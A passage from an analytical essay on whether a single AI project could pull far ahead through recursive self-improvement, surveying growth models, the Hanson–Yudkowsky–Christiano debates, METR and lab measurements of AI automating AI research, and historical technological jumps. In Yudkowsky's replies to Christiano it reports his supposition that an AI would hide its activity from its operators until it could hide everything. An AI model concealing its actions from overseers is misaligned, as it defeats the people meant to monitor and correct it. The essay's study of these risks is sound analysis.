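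In the short run, whether p is 0.95 or 1.05 has only a moderate effect on a lead. If doublings take 11 days at first, then after ten doublings they take about 8 days if p is 1.05 and 16 days if p is 0.95. In both cases, a rival three months behind would be far less capable. The difference would be decisive over hundreds of doublings, but few people expect software to have that much room to improve.

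A more serious possibility is that extra labour becomes almost useless without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu tested this by looking at what AI companies bought. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have bought much more compute per researcher. The study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in compute per employee when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

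Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. Anything above 1 means that the two inputs are substitutes, so abundant AI labour could make up for scarce compute. Their second estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's own models. As models grew, the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, no amount of extra labour can replace a missing experiment. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if a fixed group of human researchers could already make progress accelerate, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

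Neither result is secure. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and they accept that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate is also fragile, because its elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

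A bottleneck could also prevent an explosion but still allow a large lead. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a case where labour and compute are complements, and finds that an unlimited supply of AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. That would cut a six-month doubling time to six days, at least until ideas became harder to find. A project that reached this speed three months before its rival would have time for about 15 doublings.

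Chan and colleagues list ways around the bottleneck, such as using less compute per experiment or learning more from small experiments. But they also give a reason to think existing estimates of r are too high. Those estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some software advances work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of training compute but relatively small gains with little. With compute fixed, researchers might find fewer advances of this kind.

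### Newer estimates

Many of these models treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He distinguishes efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

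In Tadepalli's model, capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough for an explosion. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow progress. If only capability improves, the project has to spread the same computers over more tasks. The returns to each need to be above 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. But the range for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52, and an explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. That figure may be too high, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

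In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how strong the feedback is now. They add up every route by which better algorithms speed up the search for still better ones, including through more capable AI. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, that is, if p is above 1.

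Cunningham and colleagues then express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. To meet the threshold, each point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived. By this rough calculation, p is still below 1, though they think the feedback is getting stronger. The evidence so far therefore doesn't support treating the hyperbolic formula as a forecast.

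### Can growth blow up at all?

The equation at the start of this section assumes that every improvement feeds back into research immediately, but a project has to finish one round of the loop before it can benefit from that round. Ord's 2026 paper shows that this delay, the generation time, matters more than the size of each improvement.

Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if a project completes infinitely many generations before then. Generation times of six months, three months, six weeks and so on would allow this, because they add up to one year. Generation times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the project would never complete infinitely many of them by a finite date. And if every generation takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, so the total improvement that year is finite as long as each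 generation's improvement is.

Ord proves that capability grows without limit in a finite time if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and capability grows without limit over the generations. The second condition is easy to meet, since adding the same small amount each generation is enough. He thinks the first is very unlikely to hold in practice, because training, testing and manufacturing all take some minimum time.

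Forethought considered part of this problem. In one version of its simulations, the project uses some of its software gains to shorten training runs, so that training time halves each time the pace of progress doubles. This barely changed the results. But training runs can't get shorter forever, and Ord's limit applies once they stop shrinking.

A lead can become huge even if capability never becomes infinite. Suppose every generation takes three months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to 11 days and keeps falling, but capability is finite at every date. A follower one generation behind has half the leader's capability after the first generation and 1/256 of it after the fourth.

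The simple growth equation leaves out this kind of growth, since any p above 1 gives a blow-up date. Ord's continuous example is

dA/dt = A × log(A)

where A is capability. It could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from each other's work. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Once he takes generation time into account, Ord considers this the default form of faster-than-exponential growth.

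He expects an explosion to go through several phases. First, AI shortens the generation time, so growth speeds up. When generations can't get any shorter, growth may settle into a new exponential at machine speed. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling. If the doubling time falls from six months to one month and a rival stays three months behind, the lead ratio rises from 1.4 to 8, stays there for a while, and then falls toward 1.

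These phases would be hard to recognise while they were happening. Whether growth blows up depends on its whole future path, so measuring p above 1 for a year or two is evidence for an explosion but can't confirm one.

### How fast can a small lead grow?

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the delay into the growth equation and asks whether a small gain in capability gets larger or smaller as it passes through the loop. The answer depends on a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

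R_AI = χa/σ

In this formula, a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and training to reach the next system, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a small gain could make research 3% more productive, two-thirds of that benefit survives, and the same gain makes the next advance 1% harder. R_AI is then 2, so the gain amplifies itself, whereas it would fade if R_AI were below 1.

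In Burtsev's basic model, more money or compute speeds up the whole process without changing R_AI. Rapid progress, including the research speed-ups that AI companies have recently reported, is therefore weak evidence of self-amplification.

The delay τ between a gain and its return as better research limits how fast amplification can go. However much research a project does, a small gain can't grow at a rate above

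ln(R_AI)/τ

With R_AI = 2 and a delay of six months, the project can double at most once every six months. With R_AI = 1.2 and the same delay, doubling takes almost two years at best. Halving the delay doubles the maximum rate, while extra research only brings the project closer to that maximum.

This also limits how fast a small lead can widen through feedback. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so the gap between two otherwise identical projects corresponds to the logarithm of their lead ratio. Suppose the leader is 10% ahead, R_AI is 2 and the delay is six months. The gap can then at most double every six months, which squares the ratio each time, so the lead could be at most 21% after six months and 46% after a year. If R_AI is below 1, the same lead shrinks. These figures apply to projects that share nothing. Burtsev also finds that laboratories that share improvements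 can pass the threshold together when none could alone.

Amplification eventually ends because research problems get harder. Burtsev gives each research paradigm a limit and lets σ rise without bound as capability approaches that limit, so R_AI must fall below 1 before capability gets there. His scenarios put present capability at 0, artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit at 1. With a set to 6, R_AI is about 1.5 at AGI, falls to 1 at a capability of about 0.67, and is 0.6 at superintelligence. With a set to 15, R_AI is still above 1 at superintelligence.

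The strength of the feedback has a dramatic effect on the time between the two milestones:

| Scenario | Feedback strength (a) | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 0 | 72 years |
| Gains always fade | 0.5 | 53 years |
| Gains briefly amplify | 3 | 12 years |
| Strong but temporary amplification | 6 | 2.7 years |
| Rapid transition | 15 | less than 6 months |

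Nobody has measured the value of a, and Burtsev chose the values to produce different outcomes. The dates also depend on a baseline in which AGI arrives in 2050 without any self-improvement, so the table is useful for comparison but not as a forecast.

A new architecture or scientific insight could raise the limit and start another period of amplification. A project other than the previous leader might make the discovery, so the order of the projects could change.

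## Why would one project improve faster than everyone else combined?

The world economy already improves its own ability to improve. Engineers use computers to design faster computers, and researchers build on one another's papers. A single AI project depends on this progress. It buys its chips and electricity, hires people trained elsewhere, and takes many of its ideas from other people's publications. To pull ahead, the project would need its own cycle of self-improvement that runs faster than the world economy's much larger one.

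The usual argument is that one project could improve faster than everyone else combined if its product did much of the work of creating the next version. A faster chip speeds up chip design a little, but people still do most of the designing, and other firms build the factories. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ from earlier technologies because AI systems would do a growing share of the work of producing their successors. If they did all of it, even the current pace of efficiency improvements would expand a company's automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

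### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

Bostrom describes the speed of self-improvement with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, part of Katja Grace's reading group on Nick Bostrom's book, summarises his idea that a system's rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If 100 units of effort meet a recalcitrance of 20, the system gains 5 points a month. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would raise that to 10.

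Some of the effort can come from the system itself. Suppose people supply 90 units and the system supplies 10, which gives the same 5 points a month. As the system gets smarter, it contributes more. When it supplies 90 units, as much as people do, it has reached the crossover and gains 9 points a month. If it later supplies 900 units, it gains almost 50 points a month, and people account for less than a tenth of the effort.

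Bostrom gave some reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. For example, an AI that could read as well as a person, but much faster, could quickly learn a great deal from the internet. A participant in the reading group asked why such an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The development of language models supports this objection. Companies trained these models on internet text long before the models could do research, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028.

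Bostrom's argument therefore depends mostly on optimization power. Another participant pointed out that the effort behind particular projects increases all the time, usually without making them rivals to the rest of the world. For a project to become such a rival, either the increase would have to be unusually large or the crossover unusually easy to reach, and Bostrom's chapter gave no numbers for either.

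### Who supplies the improvement before the crossover?

Grace's own objection is that the rest of the world should be improving about as fast before the crossover. Suppose, for example, that two projects each get 90 units of effort from outside, while the leader's AI adds 10 units and the follower's adds 5. With equal recalcitrance, the leader improves only 5% faster. If the leader's AI reaches 90 units and the follower's reaches 45, the leader improves a third faster. The difference becomes large only well after the crossover. At 900 and 450 units, the leader improves 1.8 times as fast.

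However, the people outside Bostrom's system include the project's own staff, and other projects can't use the staff's work if the project keeps it secret. Suppose 30 of the leader's 90 units come from public research and suppliers, and 60 come from its own researchers. A smaller follower gets the same 30 from outside, 20 from its staff and 5 from its AI. The leader has 100 units against the follower's 55 and improves almost twice as fast, although only 10 of its units come from its AI.

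Grace's objection is therefore strongest against a small team that takes nearly everything from the outside world, and weaker against a large company that employs many of the best researchers and publishes little. But such a company's early advantage comes from its staff and secrecy, and self-improvement hasn't yet contributed much to it.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had a similar doubt in 2008, when he proposed his imaginary company UberTool. He noted that tools often help improve one another, sometimes in a circle. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve quickly. But such bursts usually run out soon, and Hanson counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. An investor in UberTool would have to believe that the company had found another burst of that size and could keep the benefits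 to itself.

Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who worked at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1960s. Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse and in 1968 demonstrated it together with hypertext and video conferencing. His strategy, which he called bootstrapping, was for the team to use the tools it had built to build better ones. He had chosen a very promising set of tools, and the computer industry later adopted many of his ideas. But his team never came close to taking over the industry, let alone the economy.

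Hanson's explanation relies on gains from trade. Specialists make most things better and more cheaply than a company that tries to make everything itself, so a project that cuts itself off gives up a lot. Suppose a project produces a fraction f of all useful improvements in AI, learns about everyone else's, and shares none of its own. If nobody duplicates anybody else's work, the project improves faster than the rest by a factor of

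1 / (1 − f)

A project that used everyone else's improvements but kept its own private would improve 1% faster than the others if it produced 1% of all improvements, 25% faster if it produced 20%, and twice as fast if it produced half. If the others also refused to share with it, the project producing 20% would have only its own work and would improve at a quarter of their combined pace. To outpace the others combined without their help, a project would have to produce more than half of all improvements.

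A large enough project could have its own specialists. One participant in Grace's reading group compared a superintelligence to a large island with a lot of internal trade that outsiders can't see. The comparison is more plausible if a single company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, as Chan and colleagues estimate. But the company would still need chips from outside, and a rival with as many chips and similar software could do the same.

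### Better tools or better thinking?

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A mouse helps an engineer edit a document, but it does little to improve the thinking needed to invent the next tool. That thinking still took place in human brains, which the team couldn't redesign. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking process would directly improve its ability to invent.

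Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why the difference matters. If a tool makes a share s of the work x times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/x)

| Share of the work the tool speeds up (s) | Whole job if that share is 10 times as fast | Whole job if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
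| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit |

If handling text and files took up 10% of Engelbart's research time, even a tool that did this instantly would have made the research only 11% faster. Yudkowsky was right that a tool can be useful to its own makers and still speed them up very little.

But AI's share of the work of improving AI can grow gradually instead of jumping from 10% to 100%. Today's systems already help by writing code and running experiments, much as human researchers do. Even an AI that can rewrite its own thinking process may find good changes hard to come by, so it can face high recalcitrance just as a human researcher can.

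Yudkowsky later used Go as an example against Hanson. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game without the strategies people had developed over centuries, and it became stronger than the versions that had used them. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence against the idea that power comes mostly from human culture, or that a single laboratory needs components from a whole industry to get far ahead. He also pointed out that Go programs went from never beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without redesigning themselves.

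That is good evidence that accumulated human knowledge can matter less than Hanson thought, but weaker evidence about leads in AI research. Go has fixed rules, so a program can practise against itself without learning more about the world, and few companies were competing to build the best Go player. Language models began with a vast amount of human writing. Chan and colleagues describe how recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models generating their own attempts and learning from whether they succeed. The same method works well for much of AI research, where an agent can quickly test a change, but in biology the feedback may be slower and more expensive.

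### Is there a threshold at k = 1?

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists use k for the average number of further fissions that each fission sets off. In self-improvement, k is the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, much like Burtsev's reproduction number. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

improvements, counting itself. That makes 2 if k is 0.5 and 20 if k is 0.95. If k is above 1, the chain keeps growing until something changes. With a k of 1.05, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 14 rounds.

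In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger defended the emphasis that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had placed on self-improvement. They wrote that this emphasis was a reply to people who thought that AI could never get far beyond human ability, or that it would leave growth rates unchanged. A commenter objected that this account left out the institute's intention, under its earlier name, to build a "seed AI" that would improve itself.

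Soares and Bensinger argued that a sufficiently smart AI will rapidly leave humans behind. Their conclusion, like Good's original argument, could be true even if ten projects reached superintelligence in the same month.

Christiano replied that improving AI is one of many things people do. He expected AI to surpass people at AI research at roughly the same time as at other work, and guessed that it would be superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before then. People would still contribute to some parts of the research while AI took over others, so progress would speed up fairly continuously, over years rather than decades. Companies could also share the improvements AI made, as they share ordinary research.

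On this view, k is above 1 well before takeoff, and crossing that threshold isn't a special event. Progress is already leading to more progress, but it starts out slow compared with human abilities. Christiano would therefore forecast takeoff speed by starting with the pace of AI progress when people do the research, then working out how much AI adds to it.

Soares answered that his view didn't depend on self-improvement. He expected thresholds because humans seemed to have crossed one in their evolution that chimpanzees did not, and then improved by means much faster than natural selection. An AI might cross a similar threshold before it could do much to improve itself. This is an argument for a sudden jump in ability, which a project might achieve without any feedback loop.

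### With or without people

The two sides may partly be talking about different loops. People and computers together have been improving computers for decades, so k for the combined process could easily be above 1 already. k is lower for AI working alone because the chain stops whenever it reaches a task the AI can't do.

A nuclear reactor has both kinds of threshold. Fission releases more than 99% of its neutrons immediately and the rest seconds or minutes later. If the reaction grows only with the help of the late neutrons, output rises slowly enough for people to control. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was about 1.0006 and output doubled roughly every two minutes. If the immediate neutrons are enough on their own to make the reaction grow, output can multiply in a fraction of a second.

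People slow down an AI project much as the late neutrons slow down a chain reaction. Suppose AI can complete a round of improvement in one day when it works alone, but a round that needs people takes a month. If k for AI alone is 0.95, an improvement leads to 20 in total before the AI has to wait for somebody. If k rises just past the threshold of 1, to 1.05, the number of improvements doubles every two weeks without anybody's help. By the time a rival reached the same point three months later, the leader would have doubled its pace about six times.

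The change wouldn't be abrupt if people had already stopped slowing the work. If a round with people takes only two days by then, and their help raises k to 1.10, the number of improvements already doubles about every two weeks, so little changes when AI can continue alone. Christiano's case is more persuasive if companies remove the human delays gradually than if a few slow human tasks remain until the end, which would favor the threshold view. That second possibility is hard to dismiss because, under Amdahl's law, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100.

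### How much AI research does AI do now?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to measure this share. The company's model Claude led an estimated 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole process would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since people have to check what Claude does. The share has doubled more than four times in six months, but it can't keep doubling, since two more doublings would take it past 100%.

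The figures for code are higher and harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May, but that doesn't necessarily mean an equally large gain in productivity. Redwood Research guessed in a 2025 post that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code.

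Faster coding also moves the bottleneck to other work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, which the company recognised as a case of Amdahl's law. Writing code is only part of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) distinguishes engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research.

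AI is making progress on research judgement too. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems beat human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed, and a case in which AI found better solutions to a safety research problem. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. But completing a project is different from running the whole programme, and *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers saw a large gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the entire improvement process.

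### Has the pace of progress changed?

The best evidence comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers both the company's use of AI and its actual rate of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate.

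METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, that estimate implies it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

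These results are a good reason to take the loop seriously, but they are far from precise. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

It is also unclear how much faster each researcher would have to work to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times, and reports that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies around 8 times. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing at the time. The post interprets this as about 40 times, which it considers much too high. METR's later finding of a doubled pace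 fits Redwood's guess better, unless researchers' productivity rose enormously in between.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining steps about as quickly as the earlier ones. Anthropic has not reached its scenario for full recursive self-improvement, in which, as The Decoder describes it, only computing power limits the pace. Still, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

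### Several loops at once

Other companies are also automating their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the company expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of AI use. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reports that the agents perform unevenly. According to Chan and colleagues, Google uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or generating research ideas, though the amount varies by task.

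An unusually fast self-improvement loop at one company would widen its lead, but a speed-up across the whole field might not. Suppose Anthropic and a rival both used to double their capability every six months, and Anthropic now doubles every three. If the rival hasn't accelerated, the ratio of Anthropic's capability to the rival's doubles every six months. If the rival now doubles every four months, the ratio doubles only once a year. If the rival also doubles every three months, the ratio stays constant.

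METR's assessment doesn't show which case applies, because it covers only Anthropic. The estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers, but the others aren't necessarily improving more slowly. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked smaller than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. None of the published figures shows one project producing more than half of all AI progress.

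Some evidence suggests that part of Anthropic's advantage comes from information it keeps private. The company told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, its rivals could catch up somewhat just by learning that information.

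## Could a project begin with a much better understanding than everyone else?

If Anthropic is right that its secrets would help its rivals, it already understands something about building AI that they don't. A future project could have a much larger lead in understanding. For example, it might find a way for AI to learn from far less data while everyone else was still making small improvements to older methods.

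In the head-start model, such a discovery could raise the project's capability at once, shorten its doubling time, or do both. Suppose two projects are level and both double every six months. If one finds a method that makes its AI eight times as capable overnight, it has gained three doublings, which would otherwise have taken eighteen months. A jump by a factor of J is therefore worth a head start of

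H = D × log₂(J)

If the discovery instead makes research easier and cuts the project's doubling time to three months, the two projects still start level, but the lead ratio then quadruples every year.

| What the leader has | Lead ratio today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discovery, but a two-week head start | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| An eightfold jump | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A doubling time of three months instead of six | 1 | 4 | 16 |
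| Both the jump and the shorter doubling time | 8 | 32 | 128 |

If the leading project has neither a discovery nor far more chips than its rivals, it leads only because it got there first, and in a crowded field it may be only weeks ahead. A two-week head start gives it a twofold advantage only once capability doubles every two weeks. Until then, the project could lose its lead after a single failed training run.

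A jump of this kind doesn't require self-improvement. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace treats a big jump in progress around human level as distinct from an intelligence explosion. The two could happen together, with the jump determining which project leads when the explosion begins.

### The case for a large jump

Intelligence might depend on a few simple ideas. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that people can discover a simple technology in a few steps, so if the technology is also very valuable, each step has to bring a lot of progress. Evolution found human intelligence relatively quickly, which may be a sign that it is simple. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes the extreme case, in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond.

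When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were major. If closing the gap takes a thousandfold improvement, ten equally important insights would each double capability. Two would each multiply it by about 32, so a project one insight ahead would be about 32 times as capable as its rival.

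The most famous example comes from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, with much the same parts, but they have never developed anything like our technology. Astral Codex Ten points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The second increase was enough for a single species to take over the world, although the first had made little difference to it.

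In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to produce a mind that could eventually handle metallurgy and nuclear physics. Evolution had selected that mind for things like making hand axes and outwitting other humans. If such a change was possible in brains, a similar one may be possible in AI.

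The change was also quick by evolutionary standards. Humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. Astral Codex Ten applies the same proportion to the history of AI since 1955 and gets about one year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI. It rightly calls this comparison "forced", because there is no reason to expect AI progress to follow the same proportions as evolution.

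Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, which discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. If accumulated knowledge matters so little, a project with a better learning method wouldn't need to learn everything its rivals knew. He also mentions AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It shocked researchers in that field, even though the original AlphaFold had already surprised them. Yudkowsky suggests that most of its parts had precedents elsewhere in AI, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them. If so, a project could understand AI much better than its rivals by knowing how to combine mostly familiar parts.

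Finally, the first AGI might be very capable from the start. AI Impacts gives the example of the first aeroplane, which was already 40 feet wide and wasn't scaled up from tiny planes. An unfinished AGI may be useless, like half a word processor. The project that added the last part would then make a sudden jump in capability, even if it had made steady progress on the parts for years.

### The case against

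Hanson thinks intelligence is a large collection of tools, most of them not fully general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says most of the value in tools generally comes from the more specific ones, and the same should be true of intelligence. Living things and industries improve through many small changes, although academic subjects often reduce to a few simple principles. He also thinks human language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clearly different design.

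Hanson accepts that a few insights are much bigger than the rest. But if a thousand equal improvements made up the thousandfold gap, each would increase capability by only 0.7%. To be eight times as capable as its rivals, a project would then need about 300 improvements that they lacked. It might find that many over several years, but a single insight could hardly provide them all.

Christiano's argument that somebody will build a slightly worse AI first would work even if intelligence were simple. Suppose a project could raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have spent $5 billion on a weaker version and used it to make enormous profits and gain a large military advantage. The project with the more powerful AI would therefore face rivals who were already rich and well armed.

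Christiano explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans differently. Evolution wasn't selecting for skill at science or technology, so it left easy improvements in those abilities unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department, so its sales shoot up when it finally hires salespeople. AI companies are always looking for useful abilities, so they are much less likely to overlook such an easy gain.

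Christiano expects large jumps to be more common in fields where people have spent little money. Computer Go used to be a hobby for individual programmers, so it is not surprising that a large, well-funded team at DeepMind got far ahead. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he expected the figure to reach trillions before AI transformed the world. By then, a newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already tried most of the obvious ideas.

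AI Impacts illustrates the economics with an imaginary gun. Suppose guns can fire bullets at 100 metres per second and would be a hundred times as useful at 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Bullet speed would jump when they succeeded, but value for money might hardly change.

This is a better argument against a sudden economic gain than against a sudden military one. A government that wanted to dominate its enemies might not care what a weapon cost. For example, nuclear weapons gave the United States a military capability that no other country had. AI Impacts found that they were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, but not clearly cheaper for the same destruction.

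### Yudkowsky's replies to Christiano

Yudkowsky agrees that weaker versions will come first, but he doubts they will matter much. They might come only hours earlier. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started, there was one that almost worked, but it produced almost no power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous aeroplane, but these were not just slightly slower versions of it.

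Yudkowsky also argues that having 95% of the technology doesn't mean having 95% of the results, or even 10%. A system built on 19 of the 20 insights it needs may be useless without the last one. Chimpanzees share almost all of our brain design but haven't got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Similarly, he knows of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

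Even a powerful early version may have little effect on the economy. According to Yudkowsky, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day doesn't help much when bureaucracy causes most of the delay. Governments may also keep a good self-driving car off the roads. And an AI that could hide only 95% of its activity from its operators would have a reason to wait until it could hide everything. He therefore expects the economy to grow at about its normal rate until AI suddenly kills everyone.

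These replies show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because a small improvement in technology can have a very large effect. But Yudkowsky chose his examples because they were sudden, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. Some of them also have little to do with secret knowledge. Bitcoin's code was public from the start, so anyone could copy it, and Bitcoin stayed ahead largely because it already had users.

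Christiano did say he would expect a very sudden takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day started, because this would release years of unused potential at once. The leading companies have instead been using AI in their research for some time and giving it more of the work as it improves, which is closer to the gradual process he expected.

Christiano's reasoning about leads also has a weakness, because the slightly worse AI he describes doesn't have to belong to a rival. One secretive project could build the weaker version, use it privately to build the stronger one, and appear to outsiders to have made a sudden jump. Preventing this would require rivals to make similar progress at about the same time, or the project to sell them its weaker AI.

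Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and then looked for excuses to dismiss the exceptions. The best way to test this default is to check how often technology has jumped in the past.

### How often has technology jumped?

AI Impacts measures a jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, somebody reaches 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In the head-start model, a project that kept this advance to itself would have a head start of 95 years at the old rate of progress.

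AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, including ship size, bridge length, book production and chess programs. The researchers counted a discontinuity as substantial if it equalled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as large if it equalled at least a hundred. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable continuation of it would have reached the new point.

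*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 20 were robust, and only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14, because one event could affect several trends. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so most technologies probably have fewer. Even so, Grace wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

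Few of the ten events resemble a project that suddenly understood something much better than everyone else, but nuclear weapons do. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, thanks to newly discovered physics and a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

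High-temperature superconductors are another good example. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Physicists thought their theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic in 1986. A year later, a related material superconducted at over 90 kelvin, which was 140 years ahead of the trend. The George Washington Bridge in New York may also be an example, since its designers relied on a new theory to build an unusually long and thin bridge.

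Most of the others had different causes:

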